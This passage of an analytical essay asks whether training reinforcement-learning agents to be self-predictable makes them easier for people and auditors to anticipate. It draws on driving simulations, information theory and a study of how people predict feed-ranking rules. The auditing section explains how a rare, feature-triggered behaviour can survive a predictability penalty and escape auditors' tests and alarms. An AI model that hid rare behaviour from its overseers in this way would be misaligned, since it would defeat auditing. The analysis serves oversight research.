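The driving experiments are closer to a case in which people would have to anticipate the agent, and their results are mixed. In the highway task, the agent drives among other cars, earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions. The Farama Foundation's *Roundabout* describes the roundabout task, in which the car follows its route automatically while the agent controls its speed and lane changes. The agent's goal is to get through as fast as possible without hitting anything.

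| Agent | Average speed | Episode length | Reward | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, PPO | 5.62 | 24.4 | 18.9 | −0.88 |
| Highway, PARL (k = 0.1) | 5.11 | 28.6 | 21.1 | −1.43 |
| Highway, PARL (k = 1) | 5.05 | 29.6 | 20.9 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 2.80 | 32.9 | 29.3 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout, PARL (k = 0.1) | 2.65 | 33.0 | 28.9 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout, PARL (k = 0.5) | 3.75 | 23.5 | 18.0 | −2.13 |
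| Roundabout, PARL (k = 1) | 3.79 | 22.1 | 16.8 | −2.21 |

On the highway, PARL's cars slow down and stop overtaking. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this "arguably, a more predictable driving pattern", and most passengers would surely agree. At the roundabout, however, cars under a heavy penalty cross at a constant high speed, about a third faster than PPO's cars. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the agent crosses as fast as it can because the roundabout is the main source of complexity.

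This makes sense for an agent that tries to limit its contact with traffic it can't predict. But a driver waiting to enter the roundabout would not expect it, particularly after getting to know the same kind of car on the highway, where the same penalty makes it cautious rather than hasty.

The haste also seems to be dangerous. In the simulator's current code, the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, a roundabout episode ends only when the car crashes or time runs out. If the experiments used the same rule, the fall in average episode length from 32.9 to 22.1 means that PARL's cars crashed more often, or sooner. This is an inference, because the published results include no crash counts, but the 42% fall in reward supports it.

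The spread of episode lengths also rose at the roundabout, from 11.7 to 17.7, whereas on the highway it fell from 8.5 to 2.6. The network predicts the roundabout car very easily from one moment to the next, but the length of its episodes is harder to predict than an ordinary car's. A crash is what a bystander most wants to foresee, but it takes up a single step, so it barely affects an average over steps.

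Predictability in all of these experiments means that a learned model made small errors. Nobody tried to predict what any of the agents would do.

### More regular steps

You and colleagues penalise variety in what the agent does, given what it observes. Their method, Trajectory Entropy RL, is the one that gave the simulated walker its regular four-phase gait. It tries to minimise the entropy of the whole sequence of actions for someone who already knows the whole sequence of latents. Since that entropy is hard to compute, a second network q predicts each action, and the agent trains on the reward

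r + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here aₜ is the action at step t, aₜ₋₁ is the previous action, and zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are the latents before and after aₜ. The weight α sets how much predictable actions are worth.

Taken literally, this entropy is minimal for any policy that always takes the same action for the same latent, however erratic the sequence looks. The regular gaits presumably come from the predictor's limits. A small network learns a repeating pattern more easily than an erratic one, and the agent gets more reward when the network predicts well. As with PARL, the agent adapts to what is easy for one particular learner to predict.

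One of the tests, though, doesn't depend on the agent's own networks. You and colleagues saved the agents' movements to files, rounded the numbers to one decimal place, and compressed the files with bzip2, a general-purpose program that exploits repetition. Across five tasks, the files from Trajectory Entropy RL were the smallest on average, ahead of those from RPC and soft actor-critic. On Walker Walk, raising α a hundredfold halved the file size. Because bzip2 has no information about robots, the smaller files are stronger evidence that the behaviour is simple for more than one kind of observer than a low prediction error is.

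Regularity didn't reduce the agents' reward, either. They outscored soft actor-critic on all six tasks, with 479 against 317 on Humanoid Walk. You et al. expect the method to do worse on tasks that call for unpredictable behaviour, such as poker. They leave applications that involve people to future work.

### First sight and long exposure

The claim that fewer courses are easier for *any* observer to forecast is true of an observer who knows the right probabilities. Anyone else also pays for the error in their forecast:

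average surprisal = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_H).

A person's average surprise at what an agent does is the cross-entropy H(p) + KL(p‖p_H), where p is the distribution of the agent's behaviour and p_H is the person's forecast. Less varied behaviour lowers the entropy H(p), but the divergence KL(p‖p_H), which measures how far the forecast is from the behaviour, can rise by more than H(p) falls. The person is then more surprised on average.

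Suppose an ordinary car waits at the entrance to the roundabout half the time and drives straight in the other half. A person who knows this has an average surprisal of 1 bit. A second car always drives straight in, so its behaviour has zero entropy. But if the same person has never seen the second car and gives driving straight in a 10% chance, their surprisal is 3.3 bits, so the more regular car is much harder for them to anticipate the first time they see it.

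This changes with exposure. Suppose the person's initial opinion carries as much weight as ten earlier cars, nine of which waited. After watching the new car drive straight in eight times, they give it a 50% chance of doing so again and forecast it as well as they forecast the ordinary car. After 80 times, they give it a 90% chance. Repetition helps any learner in this way, as long as the pattern is one the learner can consider. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which compares language-model agents with people on psychological tasks, reports that a network trained on human choices, which takes the agent's earlier choices into account, can give repetitive choices a high probability.

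*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that compressible behaviour is more interpretable and predictable. Its method rewards an agent for high total correlation, which is the number of bits saved by encoding a whole sequence of latents and actions together instead of each separately. The saving depends on a code designed for that agent's sequences, and only an observer who already knows the agent's habits has something like that code.

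The proviso about suitable patterns also matters, because when Dragan and Srinivasa gave their robot an unnatural way of reaching, people who watched up to 29 examples still predicted it badly. But a forecaster with the right kind of model may not need much repetition. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tests ROTE, a program that forecasts the behaviour of other agents, including some that follow short hand-written scripts. ROTE's accuracy was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often an agent repeated its actions, and only weakly correlated (0.30) with how often it returned to the same state.

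A description of an agent seems able to help a person predict it more than any regularity in its behaviour can. In an experiment from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people saw part of an unfamiliar agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation of its behaviour and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with explanations written by the method under test than with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. Explanations by human experts did not do significantly better than the method's. The agent's behaviour, and therefore its entropy, was the same before and after the explanation, so only people's prediction error changed.

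An auditor falls between the pedestrian, who meets the car once, and the owner, who rides in it every day. Auditors can watch for many hours, but the situations that matter most to them are the ones they haven't seen, and in those they have no more experience than the pedestrian. Very regular behaviour may make this problem worse. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) argues that people need contrasting examples as well as repetition to understand how a robot behaves, and that such contrasts are rare in practice. Someone who has watched a car keep its distance a thousand times hasn't learned from this what would make it stop doing so.

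### What an auditor needs to forecast

Even if people can forecast a compressed agent better, this may not amount to a better audit, because harmful behaviour can also be predictable. If the roundabout car always enters at full speed, anyone who knows this can forecast it perfectly, but it may still hit someone. The agent that switches off the moving obstacles is harmless in a grid world, but in a hospital corridor the moving obstacles that its model can't predict would be people, and a reward for predictability would favour keeping them out of the way.

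The natural reply is that auditors can prevent harm they can foresee. An inspector who knows that the car always enters roundabouts dangerously can refuse to approve it, but might pass a car that does so one time in fifty. This is probably the best reason to want predictable agents, but it holds only if the inspector judges the forecast behaviour separately and doesn't take its regularity as a sign of safety. People seem inclined to make that mistake. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, half of the participants moved too close to a robot whose motion they had learned to predict. The researchers suggested that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it might prevent over-trust.

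The other objection is harder to answer. Auditors are often looking for something an agent does very rarely, and a limit on average bits hardly discourages rare behaviour. Suppose that in one episode out of 1,000 the first observation contains some unusual feature, and the agent responds to it by behaving quite differently until the episode ends. To do this it must find out whether the feature is present, which takes on average

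−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits per episode.

After that, its model can predict that the unusual behaviour will continue, so the rest of the episode need not use any extra bits. An agent allowed 0.1 bits per observation can use 10 bits in an episode of 100 steps, and the rare behaviour uses about a thousandth of them.

If each bit carries a penalty of λ in reward, the response is worth keeping in training when it gains more than about 11.4λ in the episodes where it occurs. For a feature a thousand times rarer, appearing once in a million episodes, the required gain is about 21.4λ, less than twice as much. Training will tend to remove rare reactions that earn nothing, which is useful, but it will keep those that gain more reward than the penalty takes away.

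Ordinary tests of forecasting won't reveal the behaviour either. A person who always predicts that the agent will do the usual thing is right in 99.9% of episodes. An auditor has less than a 10% chance of seeing the exception in 100 episodes, and a 63% chance in 1,000.

A defender of compression can point out that one can measure the agent's information use at each observation as well as on average. If the model has learned the true odds, information use jumps by about 10 bits when the agent notices the feature. The usual figure is 0.1 bits per observation, so an auditor with access to the agent's internals could set an alarm for the jump. The same jump would be harder to spot in an agent that always uses many bits.

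Such an alarm would be useful, but it would also go off when the car correctly makes an emergency stop for a child who runs into the road, because such stops are rare and surprising. It also can't go off until the agent has encountered the feature, so for it to go off before deployment, somebody still has to think of testing the agent with that feature.

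## Why a short description in learned features can be a long one for a person

An agent can become more regular and still surprise people more, as the car that always drives straight into the roundabout did. The formula behind that example takes one line to derive. With p for the agent's behaviour and p_H for the person's forecast, as before, the person's average surprisal is

Σ p log₂(1/p_H) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/p_H) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_H).

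The first step holds because log(1/p_H) = log(1/p) + log(p/p_H). The result is the entropy of the behaviour plus its divergence from the person's expectations.

The same formula holds for the agent's model, with its forecast m in place of p_H. If the model and the person were forecasting the same thing, the person's average surprisal would exceed the model's by

KL(p ‖ p_H) − KL(p ‖ m).

The entropy has dropped out, so making the behaviour less varied does not in itself bring the person closer to the model. Training for self-predictability adjusts the behaviour p and the forecast m, and it can reduce the entropy and bring m close to p. But the objective does not include the person's forecast p_H, so the training does not push the behaviour towards what people expect.

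### Six shelves

Suppose a robot restocks six shelves that stand in a ring around a depot, numbered 1 to 6 clockwise. It carries one crate at a time and returns to the depot after each shelf, so the total distance is the same for all 720 possible orders. After training, the robot serves the shelves every morning in the order 5-2-6-4-1-3. Every order earned the same reward, so training settled on this one arbitrarily.

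The robot's latent dynamics model was trained on many repetitions of this round and predicts each new latent almost perfectly, so encoding a morning's work takes close to zero bits.

Suppose a person knows only that the robot will serve each shelf once. They give the clockwise order, 1-2-3-4-5-6, a probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 719 orders. If the robot goes clockwise, their surprisal is 1 bit. Any other order has a probability of 1/1438 and a surprisal of about 10.5 bits. For the order 5-2-6-4-1-3, the first shelf accounts for 3.6 of those bits, the second for 2.3, and the next three for 2, 1.6 and 1. The last shelf adds 0 bits because it is the only one left.

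| What the robot does each morning | Entropy | Divergence from the person's expectations | Person's average surprisal, first morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5-2-6-4-1-3 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| A new order, drawn at random | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

When a robot switches from random orders to always using 5-2-6-4-1-3, the entropy of its behaviour falls from 9.5 bits to zero. On the first morning, the person is still as surprised as before, because the divergence between the robot's behaviour and the person's expectations has risen by 9.5 bits.

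This doesn't depend much on what the person expects. Probabilities add up to one, so a person can give at most 32 of the 720 orders a probability of 1/32 or higher. Each of the other orders, of which there are at least 688, takes more than 5 bits to describe in a code based on that person's expectations. If training picks an order for reasons that have nothing to do with people, it will probably pick one of those.

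The example is deliberately unfavourable to the hopeful argument, because the task gives no reason to prefer one order over another. If the robot could drive from shelf to shelf without returning to the depot, a clockwise round would be among the shortest routes. A reward for speed would then favour it, and an observer who expects efficiency would predict it. In many real tasks, efficiency probably accounts for much of how predictable agents are to people. But that predictability comes from the task's reward, so an agent trained without any reward for self-predictability would show it too.

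### Renaming the latents

The RPC objective provably does not favour simple, readable latents, even though it rewards simple forecasts.

Suppose we change a trained agent's encoder so that it produces f(z) wherever it used to produce the latent z, where f is any smooth, invertible map. For example, f might multiply each of the 50 coordinates by ten, or mix them all together. The new policy undoes f and then chooses its action as before. The new model undoes f, makes the old prediction and applies f to the result. The agent behaves exactly as it did before, so it earns the same task reward.

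The probability densities do change, because f stretches some regions of the latent space and squeezes others. Let J(z′) be the Jacobian of f at z′, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands a small volume around z′. Both densities fall by this factor:

φ_new = φ(z′ | s′) / |det J(z′)|

m_new = m(z′ | z, a) / |det J(z′)|.

The information cost is the difference between their logarithms, so the Jacobian terms cancel:

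log φ_new − log m_new = log φ(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a).

Renaming the latents therefore changes neither the penalty nor the modified reward at any step. If one set of latents is the best possible, every renamed version of it is equally good, including versions that nobody could read.

The cancellation is useful because it prevents the agent from reducing its penalty just by shrinking its latents. If the penalty were the surprisal of the next latent alone, the Jacobian would remain, and dividing one coordinate by ten would lower the penalty by 3.3 bits a step without making anything more predictable.

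The proof assumes that the networks can carry out f and undo it, but those in RPC have limits. According to an appendix by Eysenbach and colleagues, the encoder and the model each produce a separate bell curve for each coordinate, with a spread between 0.1 and 10 and a centre between −30 and 30. A map that bends space would turn these curves into other shapes, which the networks can't produce. So in practice the exact result covers fewer maps, such as those that swap coordinates, flip their signs or shift them.

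Many unreadable latents are still possible within these limits. The shelf robot needs six well-separated places in its latent space, one for each shelf, and any assignment of shelves to places satisfies the limits. Some assignments may be easier for a small network to learn than others, but that depends on how the network learns and has no particular connection to what people find easy.

Renaming can also reverse which round has the shorter description. Suppose the robot's latents number the shelves in the order it visits them, so that shelf 5 is its number 1, shelf 2 is its number 2 and shelf 6 is its number 3. Its model then needs only the rule "add one". In this numbering, the robot's own round is 1-2-3-4-5-6, while the clockwise round is 5-2-6-4-1-3, which looks as arbitrary as the robot's round does in the original numbering.

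A numbering like this is quite plausible for RPC. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the latent as a compact representation of a sequence of actions, and for that purpose it is more useful to encode the robot's position in the sequence than its position in the room.

### What a morning of watching is worth

After one morning, a person who is sure that the robot never changes its order can predict every later morning perfectly. A more cautious person might give the same order a 90% chance of being repeated, and their surprisal the next day would be only 0.15 bits. Unfamiliar features are therefore only a small and brief problem when an agent has a single fixed habit.

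The person's difficulty doesn't go away if the agent's habit depends on something they can't see. Suppose the robot receives a wireless message each morning and uses one of two arbitrary orders depending on what the message contains. After watching on Monday, the cautious person gives Monday's order a 90% chance of being used again on Tuesday and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 719 orders. If Tuesday's message triggers the other order, the person's surprisal is 12.8 bits, which is more than on Monday, when they had never seen the robot before.

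In time the person will learn both orders. But if the two messages are equally common and follow no pattern, and the two orders begin with different shelves, the person will still have 1 bit of uncertainty every morning until the robot reaches its first shelf, however many mornings they have watched. The entropy of a behaviour depends on what the forecaster can observe, so here it is 1 bit for the person and zero for anyone who can read the message.

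The information cost includes this bit because the robot has to read the message. But if the messages follow a pattern the model has learned, such as a delivery cycle, the model can predict them, and reacting to them adds nothing to the information cost. The person, who has never seen a message, may not know there is a pattern.

### Random choices and fallen crates

So far the model and the person have differed in what they expect and what they can see. They also forecast different things.

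The model starts from the action and has only to predict what will follow. The person has to predict the action as well.

Suppose the robot has served two shelves and picks shelf 4 at random from the other four, which are all equally good choices. Once it has chosen, its model predicts a latent that means "at shelf 4", the encoder produces that latent, and the information cost is zero. A person who knows that the choice is random has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the robot chooses this way all morning, the person's surprisal adds up to 9.5 bits, while the robot's information cost is still zero. If an agent faced four equally good actions at every step, an observer's total surprisal could grow by 2 bits a step indefinitely.

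RPC's objective therefore can't distinguish the three robots in the table. All three have an information cost near zero, although one is perfectly regular and expected, one is regular and unexpected, and one is random.

Trajectory Entropy RL rewards predictable actions, but this does not fix the problem because its predictor also receives the latent from after the action. In the shelf example, that latent reveals which shelf the robot chose, so the predictor can identify the action with certainty and the random choice is again not penalized. To penalize it, the predictor must make its prediction before the agent acts, as a bystander does.

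The model also doesn't have to predict anything the encoder leaves out. RPC doesn't try to reconstruct the observation, which Eysenbach and colleagues count as an advantage. Suppose that on one morning in ten a crate falls off shelf 6 after the robot has filled it. If the latent means "shelf 6 done" whether or not the crate fell, the model's prediction is perfect every morning. For a worker who sees the crate fall, and who knew it happens one morning in ten, the surprisal is 3.3 bits.

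In the extreme case, the encoder produces the same latent whatever it observes. The model then always predicts the latent correctly, and the information cost is zero in any world. An agent like this can't react to anything, so it will fail at most tasks. But the example shows that an accurate prediction of a latent contains no more information about the world than the latent does.

An encoder keeps whatever information the agent needs to earn its reward, so if the robot lost reward for fallen crates, its latents would have to track them. Self-predictability is therefore least informative about harms that the designers forgot to include in the reward, which are the harms an audit should catch. Methods whose networks predict whole states, such as PARL, are less exposed to this problem because a crate that is part of the state counts towards the prediction error.

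### Is there a neutral measure of simplicity?

A defender of compression could answer that simplicity isn't a matter of taste. A well-known theorem in the mathematical theory of simplicity holds that the choice of language makes only a limited difference to how simple an object is.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

C_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

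Here U is a programming language and p is a program written in it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity even if it is a million digits long, because a short program can print "01" as many times as needed. If a sequence has no pattern, no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

The *invariance theorem* concerns universal languages, which can express any computation. For any two such languages U and V of the usual kind there is a constant b such that

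|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ b for every sequence x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in U that can run any program written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program that prints x, so C_U(x) is at most C_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for U written in V gives the other half of the bound. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. The constant between them may be large, but it doesn't depend on x, so one can ignore it for long enough sequences.

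If the robot's latents and a person's concepts were two such languages, anything with a short description in one would have a description at most b bits longer in the other. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who expected estimates in different reasonable languages to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a long book, but picking one of all 720 orders takes only 10 bits, so a bound with a constant that large can't show which orders are simple.

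Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call this dependence on language "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, since any given sequence has the lowest possible complexity in some language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a language by changing an ordinary universal language only so that one very short program prints the chosen sequence. A robot whose latents number the shelves in its own order has, in effect, acquired such a language through training.

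Watching the robot for longer doesn't make the theorem more useful either. A year of identical mornings is a long sequence, but describing it takes only about 9 bits more than describing one morning, to specify that the morning repeats 365 times. The constant becomes unimportant only when the description itself is long, and agents trained to be self-predictable are meant to have short descriptions.

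The same limit affects practical tests. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that file compressors approximate complexity better for longer sequences. Bzip2 was therefore a fairly safe choice for the long recordings of movement that You et al. compressed, but it would be useless for comparing two rounds of six shelves.

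A more basic objection is that the theorem applies only to universal languages, and the language people use to spot patterns doesn't seem to be universal. Romano and colleagues give the example of the first 40 binary digits of π after the point. A short program can generate them, but to a person they look like coin tosses. If a robot turned left or right according to these digits, someone who gave each direction an even chance would have a surprisal of 1 bit at every turn. Romano and colleagues therefore designed a weaker language to describe human pattern-finding. Its operations, such as printing and repeating, are enough to produce any sequence of zeros and ones, but they aren't meant to capture regularities that people would miss.

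Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, goes further and argues that there is no objective complexity. In his formalism, a vocabulary is a set of basic statements about the world, and the complexity of a behaviour is the smallest number of statements needed to specify it. If the vocabulary contains every possible statement, any combination of statements is equivalent to a single statement, so every behaviour has a complexity of one. If each of the 720 orders had its own word, for instance, they would all be equally simple to describe.

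Bennett argues that simple theories often turn out to be right because real vocabularies are limited and serve a purpose, so the rules that are useful in many situations tend to get the short names. If that is correct, people's concepts and a robot's latents will agree to the extent that people and the robot have had similar purposes. People have had to find their way around rooms and explain routes to each other, whereas the shelf robot has only had to predict its own round.

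### Information a person cannot use

Suppose the robot now draws a new order every morning and stores it in its latent, and an auditor can read the latent's 50 numbers before the robot sets off. The mutual information between those numbers and the coming round is the full 9.5 bits, but the numbers may not help the auditor predict the round.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, separate these two questions. They describe a forecaster by a *predictive family* V, the set of all rules that the forecaster is able to apply. The forecaster's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprisal that any of these rules can achieve:

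H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to y after seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) The *usable information* in X is the amount by which seeing it lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

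An auditor who cannot interpret the 50 numbers gets no usable information from them. One who can work out only which shelf comes first gets 2.6 bits, and one with a table that translates latents into orders gets the full 9.5 bits. The table adds no information about this morning's round that wasn't already in the latent. Under the ordinary definition, processing a signal can never increase the information in it, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase the usable information. This is why it is reasonable to try translating latents for people.

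They also prove that a larger predictive family never has a higher uncertainty than a smaller one it contains. If a machine can apply every rule a person can, and others too, its best forecasts from the same evidence will be at least as good as the person's. A low surprisal for the machine therefore doesn't limit how high the person's can be.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies the idea to comparing learned representations. Two representations that look different to an observer with a narrow set of rules may be identical to an observer with a wider set. For example, anyone with a six-row table can convert one of the two shelf numberings into the other without loss, but someone who can only fit a straight line to predict a shelf's clockwise number from the robot's number will account for just 18% of the variation.

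Usable information measures what people could learn to predict, but not how long they would take to learn it. It assumes that the forecaster has already found the best rule they are capable of using. People can memorise six numbers, so by this measure the fixed order 5-2-6-4-1-3 leaves them with no uncertainty, even though it has a surprisal of 10.5 bits for them on the first morning. The digits of π would leave most people with a full bit of uncertainty per turn however long they practised.

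### What it costs to learn the robot's description

The best defence of self-predictability as a guide to what people can anticipate is that people also compress information. Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The language of geometry*, conclude that people remember sequences of places by finding the shortest description in a mental language of rotations and symmetries. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, find support for a similar account of sequences of sounds and images. People can also learn new descriptions, as musicians and chess players do, so perhaps observers only need some study to anticipate an agent with unfamiliar regularities.

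One can count how much study. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use a standard sum from information theory for the total length of a description:

L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the model. A model is worth having when L(M) + L(D | M) is smaller than L(D), the number of bits needed to state the data without it.

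The reply succeeds for the robot with one fixed order. The person needs 10.5 bits to learn the order and nothing after that. Without learning it, they would need 10.5 bits every morning, so learning it reduces the total from the second day on.

Now suppose the robot follows a timetable with a different arbitrary order for each day of the year, and the person can always see the date. Learning the timetable takes 365 times 10.5 bits, or about 3,800 bits. The person can't learn an order before the day the robot first uses it, so they are as surprised every morning of the first year as they were on the first morning.

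The robot's model can learn from far more mornings than a person can. Eysenbach and colleagues trained most of their agents for 3 million steps. At six shelves a morning, that would be half a million mornings, or nearly 1,400 years of the timetable. If the robot runs without interruption, its model can also predict the date, so the robot needs almost no extra information to follow the timetable.

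RPC's penalty resembles the second term of the sum, since it depends on what the model fails to predict, but it has no counterpart to the first. The network's size is fixed in advance, and the agent loses no reward for storing 365 arbitrary orders in it instead of one simple rule. The simple rule might well be easier for a network of limited size to learn, and there is no reason to expect a robot to invent such a timetable when it gains nothing by it. But if a complicated habit does earn reward, the objective doesn't penalize the length of the habit's description.

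Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding takes a simple form largely for social reasons. People have to demonstrate and teach what they understand, so they prefer principles simple enough to explain in conversation. A system under pressure only to predict well doesn't face these demands, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows accurate prediction but is too complicated to communicate. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it fits what the two terms imply for RPC.

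Even a description that people have learned may be awkward to use. Queloz and Beckmann cite the Sheffer stroke, a single logical symbol meaning "not both", which can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. Written with it, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and few people would want to follow an argument in that form.

The last difficulty is that a short description may not help predict new situations. Queloz and Beckmann contrast two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler found laws of planetary motion that also predicted where Venus would be on later nights. A stenographer could have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about Venus.

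Someone who has memorised 5-2-6-4-1-3 is in the stenographer's position. If the owner adds a seventh shelf, they cannot tell when the robot will serve it. Even if they assume that the old order stays the same, the new shelf could come at any of seven points in the sequence, which leaves 2.8 bits of uncertainty.

A person who has watched a robot visit six shelves clockwise every morning will firmly expect it to visit a seventh shelf in clockwise order too, but may be wrong. The robot's latents might encode the round as a list of six places that happens to be in clockwise order, and such a list doesn't determine where a seventh shelf belongs. The person's short description, "go clockwise", can fit everything the robot has done so far without being the description the robot uses.

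## Which simple rules people can and cannot predict

People think of some short rules, such as "go clockwise", almost at once, but hardly ever think of others that are just as short. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) investigated what distinguishes the two kinds, using rules that order posts in a social media feed. Researchers can give a feed any rule they like and easily score people's predictions of it, although a feed isn't an agent that moves through a world.

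### Twenty-five ways to order a feed

The experiment had 1,250 participants in the United States and 25 ranking rules. Each participant dealt with one rule, and nobody told them what it was.

In the exposure phase, participants studied a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute. Six posts came from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth. Each showed its text, date and numbers of likes, views, replies and reposts. Participants could add more posts, eight at a time. In the training phase, they saw ten pairs of posts, chose the one they thought the rule would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. The test phase had 30 more pairs and no feedback. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the score expected from guessing.

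Popowski and colleagues had predicted that people would do well only if a rule met three conditions at once.

A rule is *available* if the concept behind it comes easily to mind in that setting. For example, people expect a feed to take account of likes but not the number of commas in a post.

A rule is *compact* if a person can hold it in mind as one unit. People can combine likes, views and reposts into the single idea of "engagement", but nobody thinks of likes minus twenty times reposts, divided by views, as a single idea. What counts as one unit depends on the person. Chess masters, for example, see whole formations where beginners see separate pieces.

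A rule is *aligned* if the person and the computer apply its concept in the same way. (This sense of the word is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values.) A rule that ranks posts by how caring they are is not aligned if the computer often misjudges which posts are caring.

None of the conditions concerns how much computation a rule takes. Several of the rules used ratings by GPT-4o, a large language model, while others only counted something.

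| Rule | How the computer applied it | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | a count | none |
| Most recent | the date | none |
| Severe toxicity | a neural network used in content moderation | none |
| Presented as fact | a rating by GPT-4o | none |
| Writing quality | a rating by GPT-4o | none |
| First-person pronouns | a count | available |
| Odd digits in the numbers of likes, views and so on | a proportion | available |
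| Commas as a share of punctuation | a proportion | available |
| Mentions of time | a rating by GPT-4o | available |
| Likes minus 20 × reposts, divided by views | arithmetic | compact |
| Most likes, with some posts swapped at random | a count plus noise | aligned |

Participants were right 85% of the time on the five rules that met all three conditions and 54% of the time on the other twenty. The two groups did not overlap, as accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty.

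People could predict GPT-4o's ratings of a post's writing but could barely predict the share of commas, even though one line of code can compute that share and nobody could follow the calculations behind the ratings. Using a language model didn't by itself make a rule easy to predict, since people also did poorly when GPT-4o rated how much a post mentioned time.

This is a reason to doubt that limiting an agent's information will make it predictable to people. Suppose an agent uses one of these rules to choose which of two posts to show. Whether the rule is about commas or writing quality, the choice depends on one yes-or-no fact about the pair, so the agent needs at most one bit of information. A limit on bits therefore does not favour the rule that people can predict.

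### Finding the rule and using it

Few participants worked out the rule, but those who did could nearly always apply it. After the test, participants described the rule they thought they had seen, and two of the researchers rated each description against the real one. Participants whose description matched completely had answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for those with a close match and 55% for those with a completely wrong description. Only 133 people, or 11%, had a close or complete match, and 125 of them had seen one of the five easy rules.

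People tended to make the same few wrong guesses. Among people whose rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% thought it did. Another 19% wrongly suspected the time of posting, and 17% wrongly suspected political leaning. More than 50 people said they had started with a simple idea and added more features to it after getting some training questions wrong. They usually didn't say how the features combined, and a theory that leaves this out is hard to refute and hard to use for prediction.

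Some people forecast well by relying on accidental patterns in the posts instead of the real rule. One participant put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, although the real rule was the ratio of likes, reposts and views. Two others, who were predicting rankings based on the pronoun rule, scored almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. An auditor could likewise pass every forecasting test by relying on an accidental pattern, then fail to predict the agent's behaviour in a setting where that pattern doesn't hold.

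Popowski and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier version of the study. They did not consider a rule based on the ratio of likes to views compact, yet people predicted it much better than the theory implied they would. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts for which that ratio no longer correlated with the features people had mentioned, and accuracy fell. They then dropped the rule from the final experiment, partly because it was a borderline case. Their explanation is convincing, but the final set of rules is a somewhat less demanding test of the theory than the first.

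### How strong the evidence is

The main statistical test was a logistic regression, which expresses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms, here one for each condition, one for each pair, and one for all three together. Only the term for all three was statistically significant. Its value was 1.826, so meeting all three conditions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 6.2 (e^1.826) beyond what the single conditions and pairs contributed.

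Fitted accuracy is only slightly higher when two of the three conditions are met than when none are. Adding up the printed terms gives about 48% with none, between 53% and 58% with two, and about 89% with all three.

The regression treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence, although there were only 25 rules, five of them of the favoured kind. But a simpler calculation also supports the result. The five favoured rules were the five easiest, and the chance of that would be 1 in 53,130 if the labels had nothing to do with difficulty.

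The labels are more open to question. The researchers decided, yes or no, whether each rule met each condition, though they accept that real rules lie on a spectrum. Alignment is also nearly the same as the outcome being measured, which is how accurately people predict the rule. A rule is aligned if a person who applies the concept gets the same answers as the computer, so people can hardly be accurate about a rule that isn't aligned. The results for availability and compactness are therefore more informative.

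Some rules were also contrived, as the researchers say. One ranked well-written posts higher if they had many likes and badly written posts higher if they had few. Real feeds are unlikely to work like that, and an agent probably wouldn't learn such a rule unless it benefited from doing so.

Exposure was also brief, and someone who had used the comma feed for months might notice the commas. Five words would be enough to tell anyone about them. For an auditor who receives a description of the agent, unavailability may therefore be the easiest of the three failures to repair. A description helps less when the rule isn't compact, because the description is then hard to use.

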